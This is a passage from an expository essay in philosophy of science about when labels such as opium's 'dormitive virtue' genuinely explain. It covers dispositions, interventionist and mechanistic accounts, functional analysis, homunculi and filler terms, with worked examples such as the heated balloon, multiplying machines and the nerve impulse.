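Lewis's own analysis, slightly simplified, is that an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property that would join with the trigger to cause the response, if the trigger occurred and the object kept the property for long enough. The dead wire has no such property until the device supplies it. On this view, "opium has a dormitive virtue" means roughly that something in the opium itself helps to cause the sleep, which is a little more informative than reporting that sleep follows.

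Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple "if, then" analysis against these examples. They say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without* the packing. Choi similarly says that the styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck, as long as the man is nearby. Ordinary usage seems to be against them, at least for the word "fragile", since people put "fragile" stickers on well-padded parcels and do not think the padding makes the stickers false.

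### Powers with nothing underneath

Some metaphysicians seriously give answers of the candidate's form. Dispositional essentialists hold that at least the most basic properties are dispositions by nature, and that the laws of nature hold because of them. Alexander Bird gives the example that there is no ten-ton sphere of gold or of uranium. The lack of a gold sphere is an accident, but Bird explains that there is no uranium sphere because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight.

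Uranium's disposition to explode is a strange example of a basic power, because physicists can explain it. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface to keep the reaction going, but in a sphere of more than about 50 kilograms, enough of them hit other nuclei for the reaction to run away. The disposition therefore seems much like opium's disposition to bring sleep.

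Electric charge is a better example. Electrons seem to have no parts, so there may be nothing inside one to explain why it repels other electrons. Some philosophers conclude that charge is a "bare" disposition, with no basis distinct from itself. Neil Williams replies that physicists describe particles by their dispositions because the only way to study particles is to bombard them and see how they react. This doesn't show that the particles have no other properties.

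Even if charge is a bare disposition, it differs from the dormitive virtue in a way that would have mattered to Malebranche, because an electron has one charge behind many effects rather than a separate power for each. A physicist who has measured the force on an electron at one distance from another charge can work out the force at any other distance (a quarter of the force at twice the distance) and how far a given magnet will bend the electron's path. A claim about the electron's charge therefore connects many behaviours, and any of them could show that the claim is wrong.

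Other metaphysicians appeal to *grounding*, a relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another without being caused by it. For example, a wall is red in virtue of being scarlet. These two facts are closely related, yet many philosophers accept that one explains the other. If they are right, the close relation between the dormitive virtue and the sleep might not be a problem either. But the two facts must still be different, and critics who consider the explanation circular would deny that they are.

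### Taylor's resolution

Taylor tries to make sense of both the hostile and the friendly reactions. On her account, an explanation must cite something that the thing to be explained depends on, and the kind of dependence must suit the context. She allows several kinds of dependence besides causation and grounding.

If the dormitive virtue is just the pattern in opium's effects, the pattern does not depend on it, and the candidate's answer fails in any context. If the virtue is a distinct property on which the pattern depends, the answer may be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar but would still be poor in a medical examination. People there usually want a mechanism, partly because a mechanism suggests ways to intervene. Taylor compares the answer to one in the sitcom *Police Squad*, in which a detective asks where a rock thrown through a window came from and the forensic scientist replies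 that billions of years ago the Earth was molten, and then cooled to form a crust.

*Levels of Explanation* (Robertson and Wilson, 2024) describes something similar in children. A child who asks "why?" will usually accept the answer or ask about it. But sometimes she frowns and repeats the original question, because she understood the answer but wanted one at a different level.

Taylor deliberately leaves open whether the dormitive virtue is distinct from the pattern, because she thinks this is a question for metaphysics, not for a theory of explanation. This seems fair, but it does not much help someone who wants to know whether a particular label is empty.

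### Could the label be false?

Chakravartty (2003), in *The Dispositional Essentialist View of Properties and Laws*, accepts that explaining opium's effects by its disposition to cause them can be empty. But in other contexts explanations that cite dispositions can be incorrect, and an explanation that can be incorrect is not empty. This suggests testing a label by asking whether it could be false while the behaviour it is supposed to explain stayed the same. If it could not, the label only restates the behaviour.

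The behaviour to be explained has to include the whole regularity, not just the instances observed so far. Otherwise almost any label would count as more than a restatement, because it would imply something about future instances.

Suppose the question is why some patients fell asleep after their medicine. "The opium in it has a dormitive virtue" passes the test because it could be false, since the wine in the medicine might have put them to sleep instead. The same label fails as an answer to the examiner's question, why opium reliably makes people sleep, because anything that does this has the power to do it. The candidate could make the label pass by claiming that the virtue is a tiny spirit living in the opium. That claim could be false, but nobody would have any reason to believe it. The test can therefore show that a label is empty, but passing it doesn't make a label true or even plausible.

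"The glass is fragile" is also informative in answer to some questions. If someone asks why a glass broke when it fell off a table, the answer rules out a tough glass that hit the corner of an iron stove. If someone asks why the glass breaks whenever anyone taps it, "fragile" is still informative on Lewis's view, because the styrofoam dish breaks whenever anyone strikes it and is not fragile. For anyone who equates fragility with the simple "if, then" statement, the answer is uninformative. Even on Lewis's view, the label adds only that the cause lies partly in the glass, which most people would have assumed.

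Suppose a toaster has a knob marked "browning control". If someone asks why turning up the knob makes the toast darker, "because it is the browning control" only restates the fact, since any knob that reliably did this would control browning. But suppose the manual labels a part inside the toaster "browning sensor", and the question is why the toast comes out the same colour every morning. This label could be false, because a simple timer would give the same result with the same bread. The owner could check by toasting a frozen slice. A timer would switch off at the usual moment and leave the slice pale, whereas a sensor would keep the heat on until the slice was brown.

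## Why an event happened and how a system works

Knowing that the box in the hall is a thermostat can help someone explain why the boiler fired at six this morning, but not how the box senses temperature. In 1984, Salmon drew a similar distinction between two aspects of explanation. An *etiological explanation* cites the earlier causes of an event or state. A *constitutive explanation* accounts for what a whole does by what its parts do and how they are organised.

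The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with episodic memory, the memory for particular past events. Someone who asks how children develop this capacity wants its causal history, while someone who asks how people encode such memories wants to know what the working parts are, what they do and how they fit together.

### A heated balloon

Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine that a girl called Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law is

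*pV* = *nRT*,

where *p* is the pressure of the gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273).

Suppose the balloon holds 5 litres at 20 °C, the rubber tears at 5.5 litres, and the pressure stays roughly constant as the balloon swells. The volume is then proportional to the absolute temperature. At 60 °C the gas would fill 5 × 333/293, or about 5.7 litres, so the balloon pops before then, at about 49 °C. The law also shows how Anna could have saved it. At 40 °C the balloon would have reached only 5.3 litres, and if she had started with 4 litres of gas, it would have survived 60 °C too. The law therefore explains much of why the balloon popped.

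The ideal gas law does nothing to explain why gases expand when heated. At constant pressure, *pV* = *nRT* is just the statement that a gas expands when heated, with the exact proportion added. Siegel and Craver count the added precision as progress, but they don't think that describing a fact more precisely explains it.

An explanation of the expansion has to include the molecules. Between 20 and 60 °C, their typical speed rises by about 6.6%. Each molecule then hits the rubber about 6.6% harder, and the hits come about 6.6% more often, so in a rigid container the pressure would rise by about 14% (1.066 × 1.066 ≈ 1.14). Rubber stretches, so the extra pressure pushes it outward. As the gas spreads out, fewer molecules hit each square centimetre per second, and the pressure returns to its original value once the volume has grown by about 14%. This explanation doesn't involve the hair dryer,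 so it applies equally well to a balloon in a hot car.

### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account of causal explanation is the usual way to say why the gas law helps with the popping. On this account, explaining something means showing how it would have been different if other things had been different. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give such explanations a standard form:

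*X*₁ = *x*₁, …, *X*ₙ = *x*ₙ
*Y* = *g*(*X*₁, …, *X*ₙ)
Therefore *Y* = *y* = *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

The first line gives the values of the causes, the second a generalisation that connects them to the effect, and the third the effect. This looks much like Hempel's model, but the generalisation doesn't have to be a law and can have exceptions. It must correctly describe how *Y* would change under at least some interventions on the *X*s.

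This requirement excludes some bad explanations that Hempel's model allows. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, so from the fact that a particular man takes them, we can derive that he will not become pregnant. But he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. The requirement also excludes explaining a storm by a falling barometer, since pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

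Hitchcock and Woodward's example of a modest but genuine explanation is a formula for the height of a plant,

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*,

where *X*₁ is the amount of water, *X*₂ the amount of fertiliser and *U* covers unknown influences. If an extra litre of water over the season really would have made the plant about *a*₁ taller, the formula helps to explain its height. But it would fail for a gardener who poured on a whole season's water on the last day. Hitchcock and Woodward call a generalisation *invariant* under the interventions for which it continues to hold, and this formula is invariant under rather few.

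On their view, an explanation is deeper if people can use it to answer more of these what-if questions about the same thing. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, which is about two seconds from 20 metres. Newton's theory also includes the mass and radius of the planet or moon, so a physicist can work out that the same fall would take about five seconds on the moon. Covering more kinds of thing doesn't by itself add depth. If biologists who had studied a circuit of nerve cells in one species found it in fifty others, they would not know any more about what its behaviour depends on.

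Hitchcock and Woodward also rank the van der Waals equation above the ideal gas law. For a mole of carbon dioxide squeezed into half a litre at 27 °C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 50 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation gives about 40, which is much closer to the real value. It is more accurate because it has two extra constants, one for the space the molecules take up and one for their attraction to each other. Here, knowing a little about the inside of the gas makes it possible to answer more questions about its outward behaviour.

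By this standard, the label "thermostat" helps explain why the boiler fired at six. The hall had fallen to 19 degrees and the dial was at 20. If the hall had been at 21, or the dial at 18, the boiler would have stayed off. The explanation is shallow, though, because someone who knows only the label can't say whether the boiler would have fired if the thermostat's battery had been dead.

Counting the what-if questions that an explanation lets us answer may not be enough to identify the best one. Anna's balloon contains about 10²³ molecules, and a list of all their positions and speeds would let us answer many more of these questions than the temperature does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Woodward replies that a coarse variable can make the finer ones irrelevant. Given the temperature, the speeds of individual molecules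 make almost no difference to whether the balloon pops.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionists still have no good way to favour the right amount of abstraction. Either they cannot prefer high-level explanations, or they recommend ones so abstract that they are nearly empty. She worries that interventionists put too few limits on what counts as a variable. For instance, someone could define a variable with two values, "something happened that would pop the balloon" and "nothing did", which would fit the popping perfectly but be about as informative as citing opium's dormitive virtue.

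### Do mechanists have to reject the gas law?

Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla have both used cases like the balloon against mechanists, philosophers who put mechanisms at the centre of explanation. Siegel and Craver reconstruct the argument roughly as follows.

1. Mechanists hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it describes the mechanism for that phenomenon.
2. They also hold that laws such as the ideal gas law don't describe mechanisms.
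3. So mechanists must say that nobody can explain why a balloon expanded by citing the gas law and the fact that someone heated it.

Since scientists give explanations like this all the time, the conclusion would be a serious embarrassment.

Rescorla's main example, from 2018, is a family of models of perception. According to Rescorla's *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, these models assume that certain mental processes follow the rules of Bayesian probability, at least approximately. The visual system estimates what is out there from the light that reaches the eye. The estimate depends on how probable each possibility was beforehand (the *prior*) and how probable this pattern of light would be if that possibility were true (the *likelihood*).

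Take a grey disc on a screen, bright at the top and dark at the bottom. A bump lit from above would look like this, but so would a dent lit from below. Suppose a viewer's visual system gives light from above a prior of 0.8 and treats bumps and dents as equally common. The probability of a bump is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and the viewer sees a bump, as most people do. With a prior of 0.3 for light from above, the probability would be 0.3 and the viewer would see a dent.

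In 2004 Wendy Adams and colleagues did something close to this intervention. They let people touch the shapes they were looking at, and arranged the shapes to fit light from an unusual direction. This shifted the direction that people's visual systems assumed light comes from. Rescorla thinks Bayesian models explain what people see because psychologists can use them to say how it would change if the light or the prior were different. The models contain nothing about neurons, so he thinks mechanists would have to call them unexplanatory.

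Woodward (2014; published as a book chapter in 2017) similarly defends models of memory in *Explanation in Neurobiology*. Some artificial networks can recover a whole stored pattern from a fragment, much as a person recovers a memory from a partial cue. These networks leave out most of the detail of real neurons, but Woodward holds that they can still explain memory retrieval if they correctly capture what depends on what in the brain.

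Siegel and Craver reply that the first premise is false. They hold that an explanation must cite either a relevant earlier cause or a relevant feature of the underlying mechanism. Craver and the philosophers David Kaplan and Stuart Glennan accept Woodward's account of which causes are relevant, so they can use the gas law to explain the popping and a Bayesian model to explain why a viewer saw a bump. But they deny that the gas law explains why gases expand, or that the Bayesian model explains why the visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule. Neuroscientists have begun to study why the visual system does this. One suggestion is that neurons become tuned to common features of the environment, though Siegel and Craver leave open whether "tuning" is just another dormitive virtue.

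This reply defeats the argument as stated, but only mechanists who share Woodward's view of causes can use it. Salmon, who did not share that view, thought that an unbroken chain of physical processes must link a cause to its effect, and he denied that the gas law explains even particular events. The critics' reading was also partly understandable, because Craver wrote in 2006 that phenomenal models are "complete black boxes" that merely "save the phenomenon".

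The Bayesian case is also less clear-cut than the balloon case, because a prior is supposed to be a lasting state inside the viewer, whereas Anna's hair dryer is outside the balloon. If the brain stores something like a prior and combines it with the incoming light, a Bayesian model already describes a small part of the mechanism. If "prior" only summarises how someone responds to shaded discs, explaining those responses by the prior is nearly circular. The touch experiment is some evidence for a real internal state, because the change carried over to a different task, but it doesn't show how the brain stores the prior.

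Siegel and Craver have a good point against interventionists. True what-if statements about a part and a whole may not explain how the whole works. For example, a brain region may become active whenever experimenters get people to complete a memory from a cue, yet contribute nothing to completing the memory because it only receives the result. Woodward built his account for causes and effects, so an interventionist would need to add to it to say which parts belong to a mechanism. Philosophers have proposed several ways to identify those parts, some of them interventionist, but have not agreed on one.

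### Black boxes in epidemiology

Epidemiologists, who study the causes and spread of disease in populations, often have good evidence that one thing causes another but don't know the steps in between. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), Alex Broadbent finds two opposite attitudes to this in their work. On the "mechanistic stance", nobody is entitled to infer a cause until they have identified the mechanism, while on the "black box stance", epidemiologists can and should infer causes without doing so.

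DiMarco (2021) argues in *Wishful Intelligibility, Black Boxes, and Epidemiological Explanation* that information about intermediate causes can mislead scientists about how stable a cause is, meaning how far its effect would persist in other circumstances. She calls this problem *wishful intelligibility* and thinks it is a reason to prefer black-box explanations in some contexts.

The history of scurvy includes a case that fits her description. By the end of the eighteenth century, the British navy was preventing the disease by giving sailors lemon juice, more than a hundred years before anyone isolated vitamin C. Many doctors thought the acid in the juice was responsible. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C, and scurvy broke out badly on its Arctic expedition of 1875. Someone who knew only that *lemon* juice worked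 would have had less reason to trust the limes than those doctors did.

An explanation of a mechanism can mislead even when every step in it is true, not only when a step is false. For example, bed nets prevent less malaria in places where the local mosquitoes bite outdoors in the early evening. Someone who knows that nets keep mosquitoes off sleepers and that mosquitoes carry malaria could easily conclude that nets work about equally well everywhere. Someone who had read only that nets cut malaria by a certain amount in certain villages would have less reason to be so confident.

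More detail would also have corrected the mistake, since anyone who knew when the mosquitoes bite could have predicted where nets would work less well than hoped. So the malaria case counts against partial mechanisms more than against mechanisms in general. This is still a practical problem, because epidemiologists usually have only partial mechanisms. Some statisticians worry more about the opposite error. The post *When thinking about causal inference, mechanistic or process models are important* (2025), on a Columbia University statistics blog, blames many problems on the habit of associating the word "causal" with black-box models.

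### What a selected function explains

Kidneys keep the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood roughly constant. Siegel and Craver point out that one can explain this etiologically, by describing how kidneys develop or how natural selection shaped them, or constitutively, by describing what their parts do. Glennan suggested to them that the real difference is between explaining an event, such as a balloon popping, and explaining a regularity, such as the expansion of heated gases. The kidney example is a good reason to keep Siegel and Craver's distinction, because the kidney's regulation of the blood is a regularity with both etiological and constitutive explanations.

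In rough outline, the constitutive explanation is that small knots of blood vessels, the glomeruli, filter fluid out of the blood into narrow tubes. Each tube has a long hairpin bend, the loop of Henle, whose walls pump out salt and make the surrounding tissue very salty. The fluid then passes back through this salty tissue in a collecting duct. When the body is short of water, a hormone makes the wall of the duct more permeable, so water leaves the duct by osmosis and returns to the blood.

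If Millikan is right against Cummins, the kidney's selected function is part of the reason that animals have kidneys today, but it does not explain how kidneys work. Gulls also have glands above their eyes that get rid of excess salt, and selection presumably kept those for much the same effect. But the glands have no glomeruli and no loop of Henle, and they pump a very salty liquid out through the nostrils. Someone who knew only what selection had kept the two organs for could not work out how either one removes salt.

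Conversely, someone can know how an organ is built without knowing why it evolved. Kidneys also remove waste such as urea, and an anatomist who had traced every tube in a kidney would not know from the tubes alone how much each effect had helped the animal's ancestors survive.

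## Explaining a whole by the jobs of its parts

Explaining how kidneys save water depends on physical details, such as how salty the tissue around the tubes is. Often, people know what job each part of a system does but not how it does it. Functional analysis is meant to explain how the whole system works without those details.

Cummins contrasts functional analysis with explaining a disposition by a general law. For example, a cork held under water is disposed to rise when released. By Archimedes' principle, water pushes an object up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. A cork of 10 cubic centimetres weighs about 2 grams and displaces 10 grams of water, so it rises. The principle applies to anything in water, including things that sink, and the explanation does not divide the cork into parts.

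Functional analysis divides up the disposition itself. People usually call a disposition a capacity when it is complicated enough for this analysis to be useful. The analyst looks for simpler capacities that amount to the capacity of the whole when the system exercises them in a certain order or arrangement. Cummins calls the arrangement a "program" because it could be drawn as a flow chart.

### Assembly lines and circuit diagrams

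Cummins's simplest example is an assembly line. Suppose one station fills jars with jam, the next screws on the lids and the last sticks on the labels. The line can turn out labelled jars of jam because each station does a simple task in that order. If the lid station came before the filling station, the line would turn out sealed, empty jars. The explanation is the same whether a person or a machine screws on the lids.

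Circuit diagrams work in a similar way. Each symbol stands for any physical object that has a certain capacity, and the lines between the symbols show how the objects connect. Take a lamp on a staircase that should be on when exactly one of two switches is up. An engineer could control it with four components:

- an OR gate, which gives a signal when at least one switch is up;
- an AND gate, which gives a signal when both switches are up;
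- an inverter, which reverses the AND gate's output and so gives a signal unless both switches are up;
- a final AND gate, which lights the lamp when it receives signals from both the OR gate and the inverter.

None of these components can detect by itself that exactly one switch is up, but anyone can work out from the list that the circuit does. They need to know the wiring, but not whether the gates contain transistors, relays or water valves. If the engineer put the inverter after the OR gate instead, the lamp would never light, because that would require both switches to be up and both to be down at the same time.

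The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Explanations in Psychology* (1965), had already distinguished asking what a part does from asking what it consists of. The camshaft in a car engine opens the valves that let fuel into the cylinders, so "valve lifter" accurately labels it. But Fodor thinks it makes no sense to ask what a valve lifter, as such, consists of. One engine might lift its valves with a steel camshaft and another with electromagnets. The label helps explain how the engine runs, because fuel has to get in before it can burn and drive the piston. It doesn't explain how the valves open, which Fodor says requires describing how the turning camshaft pushes the tappets. He thinks a full explanation needs both accounts.

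Cognitive psychologists draw diagrams of boxes and arrows that resemble circuit diagrams. Atkinson (1998), in *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology*, describes one for people's ability to repeat words as they hear them. It has three routes from ear to mouth. On one route, the first box picks out individual speech sounds, the second recognises familiar words, the third finds their spoken form, and the fourth splits that form into separate sounds. The diagram doesn't specify where in the brain these steps happen, but psychologists can still test its consequences. People can repeat nonsense words such as "blick", which they can't recognise as familiar words, so they must have at least one other route.

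A sub-capacity may belong to the whole system rather than to one of its parts, though. Cummins explains how someone who knows nothing about cookery can bake a cake from a recipe by citing their capacities to stir, pour and so on, which are all capacities of the whole cook. Similarly, someone who works out 27 × 32 on paper has to multiply 2 by 7 and add 5 and 1, but this is no reason to think that their brain has a part for each step. Atkinson warns psychologists against assuming that there is a box for every capacity. We can recognise espresso machines and cakes, but there is plenty of evidence that we do not have separate perceptual systems for them.

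### When an analysis is worth having

Anyone can divide a capacity into smaller ones, and some divisions are pointless. Cummins thinks an analysis is more interesting the better it meets three conditions:

1. The sub-capacities are less sophisticated than the capacity of the whole.
2. They are different in kind from it.
3. The organisation is complex, so that it does a large share of the explaining.

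The conditions go together, because it takes more organisation to get a sophisticated capacity out of simple and very different ones.

Cummins's example of a poor analysis explains the noise made by a mammal's circulatory system. Each part makes its own sound, and together the sounds make up a general circulatory noise. The heart can beat at different rates, which explains why the noise can have different tempos. This is presumably true, but it explains a capacity to make noise by smaller capacities to make noise, and the system's organisation does little more than add them together. Cummins doesn't think such an analysis gives us any reason to say that the heart's function is to throb audibly.

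He also compares a bell with a synthesiser that makes a similar sound. The explanations of how they make it have little in common, because the bell's sound depends on its physical makeup and hardly at all on how different capacities fit together. By contrast, a person and a computer might solve a problem in essentially the same way, despite their different materials, if they go through the same simple steps in the same order.

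A single labelled box fails all three conditions. Suppose someone explains how a calculator multiplies by drawing one box inside it labelled "multiplier". The box's capacity is the one that needed explaining, so it is neither simpler nor different in kind, and a single box has no organisation. Drawing more boxes helps only if the drawing shows how they connect. Someone who knew that the staircase circuit contained an OR gate, two AND gates and an inverter, but not how they were wired, could not say whether the lamp would ever light.

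A theory can explain a great deal by stating what several black-box components do and how they are connected, even if nobody knows how any of them works inside. In 1801 Thomas Young proposed that colour vision depends on three primary colours. Hermann von Helmholtz developed this into the theory that the eye has three kinds of nerve fibre, which respond mainly to red, green and blue light, and that the colour people see depends on the balance between their responses. The theory explains why a mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, since both excite the red and green fibres and leave the blue ones almost inactive. It also explains some colour blindness as the absence of one kind of fibre. Helmholtz admitted in 1868 that he had no anatomical basis for the theory. According to the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, it was widely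 accepted anyway because of its predictions, and only twentieth-century methods showed which parts of the retina do the job Helmholtz had assigned to the fibres.

An analysis can also meet Cummins's conditions and be wrong. The psychologist John Watson tried to explain how a rat runs a maze as a chain of conditioned responses, each triggered by the one before or by something the rat met as a result. The responses are much simpler than finding one's way, and the chain puts them in order. But Fodor notes that an animal that has learned to run to the right in a T-shaped maze may swim to the right without further training if the maze is flooded. This is hard to explain with a chain of particular movements, because swimming involves different ones.

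### Two ways to multiply

Cummins's two machines both deserve the label "multiplier", but one uses the school method and the other uses repeated addition. An analysis adds to the label by showing how each machine gets its answer. Given 24 × 37, the school machine multiplies 37 by 4 to get 148 and by 20 to get 740, then adds these to get 888. The adding machine starts from zero and adds 37 twenty-four times to reach 888.

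The amount of work they do depends on the multiplier, the number on the left, in different ways.

| Calculation | Answer | Partial products (school machine) | Additions of 37 (adding machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 37 | 444 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 × 37 | 888 | 2 | 24 |
| 96 × 37 | 3,552 | 2 | 96 |
| 124 × 37 | 4,588 | 3 | 124 |

This is why the adding machine takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12. The school machine takes about the same time for both, and slows down noticeably only when the multiplier gains a digit.

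Cummins calls the adding machine's timing an incidental effect, meaning a side effect of how the machine multiplies. Few people would care about the timing for its own sake, but it helps distinguish between analyses that predict the same products.

Varying only the multiplier may not be enough, though. A machine that counted out 24 rows of 37 dots, one dot at a time, would also take twice as long for 24 as for 12. Changing the number on the right could distinguish it from the adding machine. Going from 24 × 37 to 24 × 74 doubles the number of dots to count, but the adding machine still does 24 additions.

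Mistakes can also help show which method a machine uses. If the adding machine makes one addition too few or too many, it gives 851 or 925. If the school machine fails to shift its second partial product one place to the left, it adds 148 and 74 and gives 222. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* lists errors and intermediate states among the evidence that psychologists use to test their analyses. However, a single intermediate result may not be enough to tell the machines apart. Both produce 148 and 740, which the adding machine reaches after its fourth and twentieth additions.

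A mimic that calculates delays to imitate an adder is a harder case. Its timing comes from this additional capacity and is not a side effect of how it multiplies.

Cummins suggests several ways to catch the mimic. It might be possible to disable its timer without affecting its products. Or the mimic might take so long to calculate the delay for a very large multiplier that it answers late. This would probably catch only a clumsy mimic, because a number has far fewer digits than units, and a well-designed machine could work out the delay long before it had to answer. Changing the mimic's information might also change its delay. For example, a false report that adding machines are slow would slow the mimic down but wouldn't affect a real adding machine. If the mimic passes all such tests, someone may have to open it.

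Psychologists have had a real dispute of this kind about mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people take longer to decide that two drawings show the same object when one is turned further from the other. Some psychologists think the delay is a side effect of rotating a picture-like image in the mind. Critics such as Zenon Pylyshyn have suggested that people instead use what they know about real objects to estimate how long the rotation would take, which would make them more like the mimic. One could test this by changing what people believe about the object, for example by telling them that it is very heavy. If their times changed, that would count against the delay being just a side effect.

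### The homunculus objection

An older worry about functional analyses of the mind is that one of the boxes may do the thing that needed explaining. Philosophers call such a box a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man". *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (Fodor, 1968) gives a deliberately silly example. A little man in your head keeps a library. When you want to tie your shoes, he fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes*, reads the first instruction and presses a button with the same words on it. Wheels and levers then make your left hand take hold of the lace. He repeats this for each instruction until he reaches "end", then puts the book back.

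The little man can read and follow a manual, which is at least as hard to explain as tying shoes. If he can do this because he has a smaller man with a smaller library in his own head, the explanation never ends. In 1949 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle raised a similar objection to theories that explain intelligent behaviour by intelligent processes in the mind.

Fodor replies that what explains shoe-tying in his story is the instructions, which break it into steps. The little man who follows them only stands in for abilities that psychologists cannot yet explain, and by mentioning him, Fodor openly acknowledges this. Fodor also imagines the little man delegating work by ringing a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers look for laces or bend the fingers of the left hand.

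Daniel Dennett and William Lycan developed this into a general reply to the objection. Figdor sets out their conditions in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*. Each homunculus must do a different and simpler job than the whole. The same must be true of the homunculi inside it, and so on, until the jobs need no intelligence and a physical device could do them. The blog Conscious Entities gives an example from vision. A homunculus that sees the whole picture is replaced by others that recognise lines or colours, and these are eventually replaced by one that only detects whether a spot is white. The blog suggests that "black boxes" would be a better name for such simple homunculi.

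The school machine illustrates how the regress can end. One of its boxes has to multiply single digits. This job resembles the original problem, but there are only 100 pairs of digits, so the box can look up the answers in a table, which takes no skill at multiplying. Another box has to add. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, and the staircase circuit can add two single binary digits. The lamp shows the last digit of the sum, and the AND gate connected to the switches shows whether to carry 1. Relays, in which an electromagnet opens or closes a contact, can replace the switches in each gate.

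The reply fails when one part's job is as hard as the whole system's. Suppose a diagram of a chess computer has three boxes, "read the board", "choose a good move" and "move the piece". An engineer could mechanise the first and third without knowing much about chess, but anything that does the second must already be able to play chess, so the diagram leaves that ability unexplained. Promising that someone will break down the second box later doesn't answer the objection that nobody has shown how to do so.

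An analysis can also fail when every job in it is trivial. One could break the school machine's capacity to multiply down into repeated additions, and those into the work of gates and relays, but this would correctly describe a different machine. Cummins therefore requires an analysis to end in dispositions that the makeup of the actual system can explain. Otherwise, he thinks, we have no reason to believe that the analysis describes how that system performs the task.

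A part that looks simple may turn out to be complicated. In Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett said he had stopped the regress at least one step too early. He had thought of neurons as like the parts of a computer, which have nothing at stake, and had come to think this was wrong. This is not a serious problem for the general reply, because a neuron also has parts, and their jobs may be simple enough. But it does mean that a part's small size is poor evidence that its job is trivial.

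Some philosophers doubt that the parts have to be stupid. Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that the story of a clever little man in the head, though outrageously false, has explanatory content. If surgeons opened someone's head and found such a man connected to the eyes and muscles, this would explain a lot, such as how the person avoids walking into walls. Similarly, an animal may digest its food partly because a parasite in its gut digests it too. But the parasite can't explain what digestion is, since one would then have to ask what the host and the parasite have in common. Sober thinks that a little man, likewise, could explain why someone now sees the page in front of them but not what seeing is.

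Figdor argues that even mental capacities could belong both to people and to parts of people. She thinks scientists can use mathematical models to find out whether they do. In one model of simple choices, evidence for each option builds up until it reaches a threshold, and then the person answers. A lower threshold gives faster answers but more mistakes. Psychologists developed the model from human choices, and other researchers have since used it to study fruit flies. If the model also fitted a group of neurons, Figdor would take seriously the possibility that they literally make decisions.

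She seems right that repeating a capacity at a lower level can leave an explanation incomplete without making it circular. It is less clear that fitting the model would show that the neurons decide as a person does, because the mimic fits the adding machine's timing without adding. Repeating the capacity also postpones part of the explanation. A termite can live on wood partly because microbes in its gut digest the cellulose, but explaining how anything can digest cellulose still requires finding out what happens inside the microbes.

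## Labels that stand in for a mechanism not yet found

Scientists often postpone part of an explanation, as with the termite's microbes, and sometimes name the missing part long before anyone finds it. The name can help them search for the part, but it can also make the explanation seem complete.

Craver places models of mechanisms on a scale of completeness. Phenomenal models, such as Balmer's formula, are at one end and describe nothing inside the system. A *mechanism sketch* describes some of the parts, activities or organisation but has gaps. An ideally complete description, at the other end, includes everything relevant to every aspect of the behaviour. Few if any models are that complete, and Craver thinks one that was would be too unwieldy to help anybody understand the system.

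Models also fall on a separate scale, according to how well they describe the actual system. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, but its author may have no idea whether those parts exist. A *how-actually* model describes the real parts and what they do. Craver's example is that people can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people do not multiply that way. *How-plausibly* models fall in between and roughly fit what people already know about the system's insides.

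A model can rate high on completeness and low on accuracy, or the reverse. Suppose the thermostat in the hall contains a chip. A drawing that shows every screw in a bimetal thermostat is nearly complete, but it shows only how a thermostat could work. "A sensor somehow operates a relay" is very sketchy, but it is true of the thermostat in the hall.

Readers can at least tell from the word "somehow" that something is missing. Craver worries more about *filler terms* such as "encode", "process", "represent" and "inhibit", which indicate that a part does something without specifying what. He considers them harmless when people acknowledge the gap and treat the word as a placeholder for future work, or when they could replace the word with something scientists in their field already understand. For example, a biologist who says that a stretch of DNA "codes for" a protein can describe how the cell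 copies the DNA into RNA and then reads the copy three letters at a time, adding one amino acid for each triplet. Otherwise, Craver thinks a filler term gives only an illusion of understanding. Neuroscientists sometimes call people who draw diagrams full of such terms "boxologists".

### The equations for the nerve impulse

Craver's main example is the nerve impulse, or action potential. The inside of a nerve cell is normally about 60 to 70 millivolts negative. During an impulse, it briefly becomes positive and then falls back, and this change travels along the fibre.

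The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley studied the impulse in the squid's giant nerve fibre using the voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen level while the experimenter measures the current. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* (Catacuzzeno, Michelucci and Franciolini, 2025) describes how Hodgkin and Huxley separated this current into its components. When they replaced the sodium outside the fibre with choline, which cannot cross the membrane, the early inward current disappeared. They subtracted the remaining outward current, which was mostly potassium, from the total to get the sodium current.

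Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, summarised the results in an equation for the total current *I* through a square centimetre of membrane:

*I* = *C* d*V*/d*t* + *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) + *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) + *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ)

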